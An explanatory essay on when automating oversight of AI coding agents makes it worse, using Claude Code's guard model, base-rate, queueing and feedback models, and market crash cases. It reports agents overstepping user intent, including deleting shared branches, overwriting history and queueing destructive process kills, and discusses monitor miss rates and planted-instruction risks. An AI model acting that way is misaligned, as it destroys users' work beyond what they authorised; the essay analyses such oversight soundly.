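# When speeding up a flawed process makes AI-assisted oversight worse

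## What it means to speed up a flawed process

Overseeing an AI system means watching its behaviour and stepping in when something goes wrong. People long did this by hand, but that has become hard with coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software for a user. An agent that asks permission for each command can interrupt its user dozens or hundreds of times a day. Developers have therefore begun to automate parts of this work, often with a second AI model that reads the agent's commands and blocks some of them without asking anyone.

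Automating a check can make it faster without fixing its flaws. If an automated check works from poor information, applies a poor rule, or makes mistakes faster than people can correct them, it can do more damage in an hour than a slow check does in a week. Whether anyone ends up worse off also depends on how the slow check would have handled the same cases, since people make many mistakes too.

### Five stages, and one deleted branch

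Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a log of occasions when its agent Claude Code went further than a user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of them. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can be stored on the user's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

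Now put a monitor between the agent and the server. Oversight of that command has five stages:

1. **Detect.** The monitor flags the delete command.
2. **Triage.** Someone or something sorts the alerts by urgency, and the deletion goes ahead of a flagged request to install a package.
3. **Decide.** A person or a program judges whether the user authorised the deletion.
4. **Act.** The software blocks the command or lets it run.
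5. **Correct.** If the decision was wrong, somebody finds out later, restores the branch and, with luck, changes whatever produced the error.

The first four stages have a precedent in general research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and proposed that designers decide whether and how far to automate each function. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. Correction needs its own stage here because someone has to keep up with undoing the mistakes that a faster process makes.

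Claude Code used to leave the decision to the user by default. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a guard model makes the decision and the software acts on it, though people are still largely responsible for correction.

### Counting the errors

The guard model works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it flags a command, the model reasons at length in a second pass before answering. Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and on 52 real commands that went beyond what the user wanted.

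The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a check flags. It was 8.5% after the first pass and 0.4% after both. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a check lets through, and it moved the other way, from 6.6% to 17%. (With 52 cases, 17% is about nine commands, so the figure is rough.)

Neither rate tells a reviewer how many alarms are real. For that one needs the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, then follows from Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*:

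precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is harmful. Anthropic's error rates would then give these results for 100,000 commands:

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands stopped (of 100) | 93 | 83 |
| Harmful commands let through | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless commands stopped (of 99,900) | about 8,490 | about 400 |
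| Precision | 1% | 17% |

So even when a check wrongly stops only one harmless command in 250, five in six of its alarms are false. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, the share of alarms that are correct after both passes drops to 2%.

This arithmetic was familiar in computer security well before AI agents. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considered a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only around 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. No experiments on security staff existed to confirm this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper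 mills and large ships.

Serious misbehaviour by coding agents also seems to be rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal agents' sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 of them set off moderate-severity alerts. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

Reversibility, the last of the basic terms, means how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo the effects of an action. A colleague who happens to have a copy of the deleted branch can restore it in a minute, but if nobody has one, the work may be lost. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify nearly a million agent actions and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical case. That share is small, but it comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample.

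### Three flaws

The first cause of a wrong branch decision is bad input data. Anthropic's guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. Anthropic withholds the results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. As a result, when an agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned such a job, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. A faster guard would still lack that information. More information seems to help. Anthropic later gave the guard facts such as whether a code repository is public, and after a round of changes that were mostly additions of this kind, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

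A bad decision rule causes harm even when the data are good. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had correctly identified the danger but accepted too weak a sign of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes), the guard treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

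Speeding up a flawed process can produce mistakes faster than people can correct them. Suppose a team's agents wrongly delete two branches a day, and the one engineer who handles repairs can trace and restore five, so every branch is recovered. If the agents and their guard run ten times as fast with the same error rate, the agents wrongly delete twenty branches a day. The engineer can still restore only five, so the backlog grows by fifteen branches a day.

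In that example, "speed" could mean answering each case sooner or handling more cases. If a check answers sooner but handles the same number of cases, the number of errors stays the same. If it handles more cases, errors increase, but the harm grows in proportion to the useful work as long as people can keep up with repairs. Harm grows faster than the useful work when repairs fall behind, a condition that queueing models define precisely, or when the errors cannot be repaired.

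### Hammer's argument

Warnings against automating a bad process commonly go back to Michael Hammer's 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate". Hammer, a consultant, argued that heavy spending on information technology had disappointed American companies because they left their existing procedures intact and used computers "simply to speed them up".

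Ford was his main example. In the early 1980s its North American accounts payable department employed more than 500 people, and managers hoped that new computer systems would let them cut about 20% of the staff. Then they looked at Mazda, which did the same job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was five times as big as it should have been.

Ford's clerks had to match 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice before they could pay. They spent most of their time on cases where the documents didn't match. Ford abolished the invoice instead of helping them investigate faster. Under the new process, buyers entered each order in a shared database. A clerk at the loading dock checked arriving goods against the order, accepted those that matched and sent back the rest. The computer compared three items and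 prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, it needed 75% fewer people and its records became more accurate.

Ford used only a database, not AI. Hammer's other main case, the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, used an expert system, a program of hand-written rules that people at the time counted as AI. Like Ford, it redesigned the job first, putting one person in charge of an application that up to 19 people had handled before.

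Hammer argued that speeding up a process leaves its defects in place, but people now draw from his work the stronger claim that speed multiplies them. His evidence also consisted of success stories he chose as a consultant. Reengineering later got a bad reputation, and its three most influential founders, including Hammer, apologised publicly starting in 1995, according to *Revisiting Reengineering* in strategy+business. That history is stronger evidence against tearing down whole processes than against his explanation of why computers had disappointed.

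The same diagnosis applies to the deleted branch. A faster judge of delete commands is like a faster invoice clerk. The equivalent of abolishing the invoice is to run the agent where it cannot delete shared branches, so that nobody has to judge the command. Anthropic offers such an environment, called a sandbox, but acknowledges that users must reconfigure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

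### Speeding up one stage or all of them

Speeding up one stage of a process can save very little time overall. In an example from Hammer's article, an insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in process, during which people worked on it for 17 minutes. Doubling the speed of that work would have saved less than nine minutes. The bottleneck, the slowest stage, which limits the whole process, was passing papers between departments.

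AI has produced a similar imbalance in software development. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) drew on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs recorded by the company CircleCI. Between the first quarter of 2026 and August, daily activity on new lines of work rose 40%, while activity on the main version of the code rose 17%. Reviewing and merging had not kept pace with writing, so unfinished work piled up. Quality did not collapse, however, and success rates on the main version had recovered from a five-year low.

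DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by a research group at Google Cloud, comes closer to the idea of multiplied defects. It described AI as an "amplifier" of both an organisation's strengths and its dysfunctions. Teams that used AI more delivered more changes, and more of their changes failed or needed rework. In the foreword, the researcher Gene Kim concluded that when AI speeds up development, the people who control it must speed up too.

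This advice only partly helps oversight. Speeding up detection alone gives reviewers more alerts than they can handle. Speeding up detection, decision and action together clears the backlog, but it also removes the delay in which a colleague might have noticed that the branches on the list were still in use. Mistakes like that then have to be caught during correction.

### The case against waiting

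Slow oversight also fails, and its failures seldom lead to an incident report. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone proves little, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task in which one request had been changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the guard model blocked 89% of the same commands.

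Delay also causes harm. In one long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors. The guard flagged the commands before they ran, whereas even a careful reviewer reading the log the next morning would have been too late to stop them. Delay can also hurt people whose requests are harmless. An applicant whose papers spend 22 days between desks, for example, may have no insurance in the meantime.

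Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but it does not claim that the guard beats every human. It called the 17% miss rate "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Much of the disagreement about automated oversight is about whether to compare it with the attentive reviewer described in procedure manuals or with a tired one who has already clicked "approve" fifty times.

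### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

An incident report traces the causes of one failure. With good logs, an investigator can show that the agent deleted the branches because of a pattern match, that it chose the pattern after a vague instruction, and that asking the user a question would have prevented the deletion. This establishes how speed or a bad rule did harm in one case, but not how often that happens, because people investigate when something has gone wrong. A company's list of averted disasters has the opposite bias because it includes only successes.

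Field observation covers ordinary days, so it yields rates, but the groups it compares usually differ in more than one respect. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The guard may have prevented some of these actions in auto mode. But people may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, or the systems may have flagged more trivial matters in auto mode, which would lower the percentage without making anyone safer. DORA acknowledges a similar limit in its own measures of software delivery, which can show that a team releases rarely but not whether the cause is old code, heavy bureaucracy or exhausted staff.

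An experiment deals with that problem by controlling what differs. Anthropic's testers and its guard model judged the same dangerous commands, so easier cases cannot explain the difference in what they caught. But experiments are less realistic and narrower in scope. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and the study measured a single decision, not how long a team would take to discover a wrong approval or how many it could repair in a day. To measure those, researchers would have to run whole oversight processes at different speeds, with real queues and repairs, and let some of them fail.

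## Theory: when more speed produces more harm

Until someone runs such trials, simple mathematical models can show how extra speed should affect an oversight process. The four most important models cover errors that accumulate before anyone notices, the queue in front of a busy reviewer, false alarms when harm is rare, and corrections based on old measurements. The mathematics is the same whether the fast part of the process is an AI model or a fixed rule.

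### Exposure

Suppose an automated process takes *r* actions an hour and a share *e* of them are wrong. If *T* hours pass before somebody notices and stops it, then

wrong actions = *r* × *e* × *T*

With a 2% error rate and 24 hours to detection, 100 actions an hour produce 48 wrong actions, and 10,000 an hour produce 4,800. The model assumes that the error rate doesn't change with speed, that all mistakes are equally bad, and that nobody repairs any before detection.

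When a team speeds the process up by a factor of *s*, the number of wrong actions stays the same only if *e* × *T* shrinks by the same factor. After a hundredfold speed-up, the team would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.02%, or the time to detection from 24 hours to about 14 minutes. It could also cut both, for example to 0.2% and 2.4 hours.

This break-even condition may be too strict for small, separate mistakes such as misfiled tickets, because the useful work grows with speed too. Someone who accepts 48 errors among 2,400 actions might reasonably accept 4,800 among 240,000. Accepting the same error rate is less reasonable when mistakes add up to something worse. A bank that wrongly closes 48 accounts can phone each customer and apologise, but it can't do that for 4,800.

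The amount of work also matters. Suppose an agent has a list of 100,000 old branches to delete, and someone checks on it after a day. The slow agent has got through 2,400 of them by then and is stopped with the rest untouched. The fast agent finished the whole list in ten hours, with 2,000 wrong deletions. With a list of only 2,000 branches, both agents would finish before the check and make 40 mistakes each.

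So far *T* has been a fixed number of hours, as it is when somebody reads a log every morning. Some monitors count errors instead, and a faster process triggers those sooner. Suppose an alarm goes off after 20 errors and a person then takes an hour to respond. At 100 actions an hour, the 20 errors take ten hours to appear and two more follow during the response, for a total of 22. At 10,000 actions an hour, the alarm goes off after six minutes, but 200 more errors follow during the response, for a total of 220. The faster process does no more harm before the alarm, and nearly all of its harm occurs during the hour the person takes to respond.

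Engineers can also limit how much of the work a new process touches. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook for people who run online services, describes sending a small share of traffic to a new version of a program and comparing it with the old one. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. The calculation assumes that engineers detect failures as quickly in the small trial as in a full release, which may be optimistic because a small trial produces fewer errors to notice. In Google's example, the failures barely show up in the overall figures, and engineers see them clearly only when they plot each version separately.

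The team could make the process with 10,000 actions an hour break even by sending only 1% of its actions through the new automation until someone had checked the results. In effect, it would run the fast process at the old speed for the first day.

### Queues

The hours to detection often include time that an alert spends waiting for a person. In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random and independently of one another. A single reviewer takes them one at a time, and most reviews are short while a few are long. (Strictly, the review times follow an exponential distribution.) The mean time from an alert's arrival to a decision is then

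mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates measured per hour. For a reviewer who can handle ten alerts an hour, it gives these results:

| Alerts arriving per hour | Mean time to a decision | Average number of undecided alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

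The wait grows so steeply because a reviewer cannot save idle time for busy hours. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten alerts an hour and 14 arrive in one hour, leaving a backlog of four. If five alerts normally arrive each hour, the reviewer has room for five more and clears the backlog in less than an hour. If 9.9 normally arrive, the reviewer has room for only one extra alert every ten hours, so clearing the backlog takes about 40 hours, and another busy hour will probably come first.

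Speeding up the stage before the reviewer can therefore slow down the whole process. For example, a company's old scanner might take half an hour to flag a suspicious command and raise five alerts an hour. Adding the reviewer's 12 minutes, a decision would take 42 minutes. If the company switched to an AI monitor that flagged commands instantly but raised 9.5 alerts an hour, a decision would take two hours.

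When a queue keeps growing, people usually spend less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that review is substantive only while the number of AI outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the reviewers' available time. Training, tools and hiring can add reviewer time, but not as fast as AI can add outputs. If the shortage lasts, reviewers keep signing off on the work without really checking it.

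Cutting corners in this way need not be laziness. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a reviewer who weighs the benefit of checking a draft against the delay to everything else in the queue. Let *p* be the chance that an AI draft contains an error, *K* the loss if the error gets through, κ the rate at which checking removes the risk, and θ the cost of the reviewer's time. The first moment of checking is worth κ*Kp* per unit of time, so a rational reviewer looks at a draft only if

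*p* > θ / (κ*K*)

When the queue is long, θ is high and the reviewer lets more drafts through unread. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, and the time spent checking them lengthens the queue. The reviewer then looks at a draft only if its error risk is above about 33%, up from about 11%, and so checks least carefully when there are the most errors to find.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that AI assistance can lengthen the wait even when it shortens the average task, because a few very long tasks delay everything behind them. In their example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the person misses and that creates extra work later. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but task times vary more. If an average of 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, their formula gives a mean wait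 of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks per hour, AI shortens the wait instead, and at 0.9 tasks per hour it cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

The numbers are illustrative, and the penalty in the lightly loaded case is smaller than it looks, because the total time, including both the wait and the task, is about 1.55 hours either way. The result is stronger evidence against judging a tool by average task time than against using AI when the workload is light.

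In some computer systems, a backlog also creates new work because programs resend unanswered requests. The overload can then outlast its original cause, which engineers call a metastable failure.

### Base rates

Many of the alerts in a reviewer's queue are false, and a faster process produces more of these false alerts. Suppose a company's AI agents take one million actions in a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It raises 80 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.6% of its alerts are real. At five minutes each, the alerts take 423 hours to review, which is a day's work for 53 people and more than five hours for each harmful action they find.

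The effect of running the agents ten times as fast depends on where the harm comes from. If the agents' own mistakes cause it, harmful actions probably increase tenfold too. The share of alerts that are real stays at 1.6%, and the review takes 4,230 hours. If the harm comes from a fixed number of outside attackers, there are still only 80 real alerts, now among 50,080, so the share drops to 0.16%. Axelsson expected something like the second case in computer security, because faster computers would produce more log data but intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same rate.

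Catching more of the harmful actions hardly improves these figures. A monitor that caught all 100 would raise the share of alerts that are real from 1.6% to 2%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 12,500.

Hiring 53 reviewers might not solve the problem either, since Axelsson expected people to ignore alarms that were mostly false even when they had time to check them all. He cited security lore from a 1948 source that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during a building's normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

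Recent detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run about 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every real one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict unethical behaviour from the beginning of an agent's run. It assumed a higher base rate, 8%, and counted a monitor as useful if it caught at least 75% of the bad runs and at least 70% of its alarms were correct. None of the models met both requirements.

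*What Standard Evaluations Hide* also found that detectors flagged harmless runs more often when those runs resembled attacks. This undermines the assumption in the arithmetic above that every harmless action is equally likely to set off an alarm. A monitor tested on routine work may therefore do worse when agents take on more unusual tasks.

One response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative. For example, suppose waiting allows the million actions to go through a second check with the same error rates, and reviewers see only those that both checks flag. If the two checks err independently, 64 real alerts and 25 false ones remain, and the review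 takes seven and a half hours instead of 423. However, 16 more real cases are missed, and harm may occur during the wait. The benefit is also smaller if the checks' errors are correlated, because they then raise many of the same false alarms.

### Why people report too much

The base-rate model treats the false alarm rate as a property of the detector, but often a person chooses it by deciding how suspicious something must look to be reported. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, analysed that choice for banks, which must report possible money laundering to the government.

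In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is suspicious. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how worried the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but not if the bank reports an innocent customer.

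If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. With a moderate fine, it monitors them and reports only the suspicious ones. If the fine is very high, the bank reports everything, since even an innocent-looking transaction could turn out to be laundering. The government then learns no more than it would from no reports at all. So as fines rise, the share of laundering that the government prosecutes goes up and then falls back to where it started. Takáts named this pattern the "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve in economics, on which very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

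Cheaper reporting can produce the same flood without any change in the fine. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering, that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, and that the government uncovers 1% of the laundering that banks do not report. An innocent-looking transaction then has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering. With a fine of $1 million, keeping quiet about it costs the bank an expected $11:

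0.0011 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 ≈ $11

If a report costs $50 to file, the bank doesn't report the transaction. (The American agency that collects these reports estimated that each one took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.) If software cuts the cost to $5, the bank saves money by reporting the transaction and all others. For every 10,000 transactions, the number of reports the government receives then rises from 1,080 to 10,000, while the number about real laundering rises only from 90 to 100.

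The government in the model spreads its effort in proportion to the chance of finding laundering. With these numbers, it uncovers about 74% of the laundering in the reports when the bank reports selectively, but only 9% when the bank reports everything. The share of all laundering that it prosecutes falls from 67% to 9%, even though the bank's signal is as good as before. Takáts foresaw this risk from new technology and suggested charging banks a fee for each report or lowering the fines.

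American figures from the time fit the theory. Fines rose steeply, and the yearly increase in banks' reports more than doubled, from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to about 45,000 in 2001–2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But many other things changed in those years, including the priorities of American law enforcement after September 2001, so we cannot conclude from the figures that excess reports caused the decline. Italian evidence counts against the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure to report can evidently make banks search more carefully as well as report more freely, at least at the level of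 pressure the Italian inspectors applied.

Neither case concerned AI, but whoever sets the threshold of an AI monitor faces a similar choice. If they are blamed for missed attacks but don't have to answer for the reviewers' time, they do best by flagging nearly everything.

### Delayed feedback

Automated systems often correct themselves by measuring an error and acting to reduce it. This works badly when the measurement is old. Suppose a program controls how many coding agents a company runs at once, and a sudden change in the workload leaves 100 too many running. Once an hour, the program removes 80% of the measured excess. With up-to-date measurements, it stops 80 agents, then 16 of the remaining 20, leaving only 4 too many after two hours.

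Now suppose each measurement is an hour old. In the first hour, the program does nothing because its measurement predates the change. In the second, the measurement shows an excess of 100 agents, so the program stops 80, which leaves 20 too many. In the third, the measurement still shows an excess of 100 because it was taken before those 80 were stopped, so the program stops another 80 and leaves the company 60 agents short.

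In general, if *x*ₜ is the error at step *t*, and each correction is a fraction *k* of the error measured *d* steps ago, then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *k* *x*ₜ₋d

The error eventually disappears only if *k* is small enough. Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, credit Levin and May with the exact condition, which in this notation is

0 < *k* < 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2))

The upper limit is 2 when the measurement is current, 1 when it is one step old and 0.62 when it is two steps old. The program's value of 0.8 is below the limit for a one-step delay but above the limit for a two-step delay. At *d* = 1, the company swings between too many agents and too few, but the swings shrink: 100 too many, 76 too few, 55 too many, 38 too few. At *d* = 2, they grow: 100 too many, 156 too few, 215 too many, 320 too few. A real company cannot run fewer than zero agents, so the swings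 would eventually stop growing but would continue.

Acting more often on equally late measurements has the same effect as a longer delay, because *d* counts steps, not hours. If the measurements are an hour old and the program acts every half hour instead of every hour, *d* rises from 1 to 2. This makes the previously stable program unstable, although its rule and data are unchanged. If it acted every minute, *d* would be 60, and each correction would have to stay below about 2.6% of the measured error to keep the program stable.

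The model assumes a constant delay and corrections in strict proportion to the error. Internet traffic control, which uses fixed rules and no AI, roughly fits these assumptions. A sender learns from lost data that a link is too full and adjusts its rate, but that information reaches it late. In *Delayed Stability and Performance of Distributed Congestion Control*, Zhang, Kang and Loguinov (2004) calculated that under one such rule with *k* = 0.5, the rate settled when feedback was up to two steps late but diverged at three steps, where the limit on *k* is 0.45. In a more realistic network simulation, a sender with a delay of 90 milliseconds settled after some swings. With a delay of 120 milliseconds, it never settled and repeatedly overshot the link's capacity by 200%.

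A faster link can also cause instability. Low, Paganini and colleagues analysed a standard combination of internet traffic rules and found that it became unstable when delay increased and, "more strikingly", when link capacity increased.

Zhang and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to make corrections smaller as the delay grows, which requires a reliable estimate of the delay. The other is to apply each correction to the measured state instead of the current one. For example, if the company had 500 agents when the measurement showed 100 too many, the program sets the number to 420. If the program receives the same measurement again, it sets the number to 420 again instead of stopping another 80 agents.

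### When speed reduces harm

Extra speed helps most at the bottleneck. If 9.5 alerts arrive every hour, raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 an hour to 12 cuts the mean time to a decision from two hours to 24 minutes. An AI assistant that drafts decisions could provide that capacity, but only if checking its drafts and fixing its mistakes takes less human time than deciding without it.

Even then, the team may need to use the assistant for most of its work. In the earlier example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand and 0.85 hours with AI. If 11 tasks arrive for every ten hours of staff time, the team has to handle at least 61% of them with AI to stop the backlog from growing. If 12 arrive, it falls behind even when it uses AI for all of them. For that situation, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important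 ones or adding reviewers.

A quick automatic response reduces harm when delay would do serious damage and a wrong response is easy to undo. The monitor in the million-action example raises about 62 false alerts for every real one. Blocking every flagged action without waiting for a person is therefore worthwhile only if the harm prevented in the real case is more than 62 times the harm done by a wrong block. If a wrong block delays a harmless command by a minute, the harm prevented has to outweigh about an hour of delay. The deletion of a customer database would easily do more harm than that. If the response is to permanently delete the user's account, very few threats are serious enough to justify making it automatic.

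Speed can also make each mistake smaller. According to Google, automating software releases lets engineers release more often, so each release contains fewer changes and is easier to reverse, and fixes reach users sooner. But most of Google's incidents begin with a new release or a changed setting, so frequent releases help only if engineers notice the bad ones and can reverse them quickly.

In systems that correct themselves, measurements have to speed up along with actions. If the company gets its agent counts after half an hour instead of an hour, the program can act every half hour with *d* still at 1, and the swings die out in half the time.

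## Market crash investigations: automated trading and automated halts

Exchanges record the exact time of every order, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash almost second by second. Two American cases involved fast programs, one that relied on a poor measurement in 2010 and one that ran faulty code in 2012. Both programs followed fixed rules and used no AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

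On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes. They recovered most of that second fall almost as quickly. That September, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash.

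The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, citing The New York Times, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the trader could have sold the contracts in one block, given the order to a broker or managed the sale personally. The trader instead used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

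The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months. That time it traded partly by hand, used programs whose rules also included price and time, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The company had changed both the speed and the rule, so the comparison cannot show how much harm each change did.

Volume, or how often contracts change hands, was a poor guide to liquidity, or how much the seller could sell without pushing the price down. Liquidity depends on how many buyers want to keep what they buy. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, bought many of the first contracts. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 and began to sell. Few other buyers were left, so the firms mostly traded with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000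 contracts, about half of all trading in that time, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The seller's program counted this rapid resale as volume and sold faster.

That is a feedback loop, an arrangement in which an action changes the measurements that determine the next action. A simplified calculation, which is not from the joint report, shows how strong it can be. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the program's own sale. The program's sales then settle at

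sales per minute = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*m*)

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells (*m* = 1), the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. At *m* = 6 it sells about 1,960, and at *m* = 10 it sells 9,000. If *m* is above about 11, its sales keep growing.

The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At the low point, the buy orders waiting in that market totaled about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose. The program kept selling until about 2:51, and the recovering market absorbed its remaining contracts.

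The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall in futures, although bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. Many individual shares still fell further in the next few minutes. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices looked wrong, which was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell "at any price" were then matched with bids as low as one cent, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

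The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from their level just before the crash. This was a crude remedy. An investor who had sold at a 55% loss got nothing back. A trader who had bought a share at a 70% discount and resold it after the recovery could lose the purchase but still owe the buyer a share. Firms told the investigators that not knowing which trades would stand made them less willing to trade in a crisis.

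### The dispute over causes

The exchange's owner objected that the sell program accounted for less than 9% of E-mini volume while it ran, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Several researchers have since looked for other causes. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) used a measure they had developed to argue that trading had become dangerously one-sided hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) replied that the measure peaked only after the crash and mostly reflected volume and volatility.

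Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of individual accounts and found that high-frequency firms traded during the crash much as they had on the days before. This counts against the idea that a sudden change in their behaviour set off the crash, but it also means they did not step in to absorb the selling. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) pointed to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with the prices of funds tracking the same index. Without it, buyers of those funds could not help absorb the E-mini sales.

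In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, with placing large sell orders that day and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) concluded that the spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They blamed the state of the market combined with the way the large sale was carried out.

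These studies weaken the claim that one program crashed the market by itself. But they give no reason to think volume was a safe guide for the program, and relying on volume works worst when real buyers are scarce.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

At Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, the fault was in the firm's own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code in place. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

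In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of those positions cost it more than $460 million.

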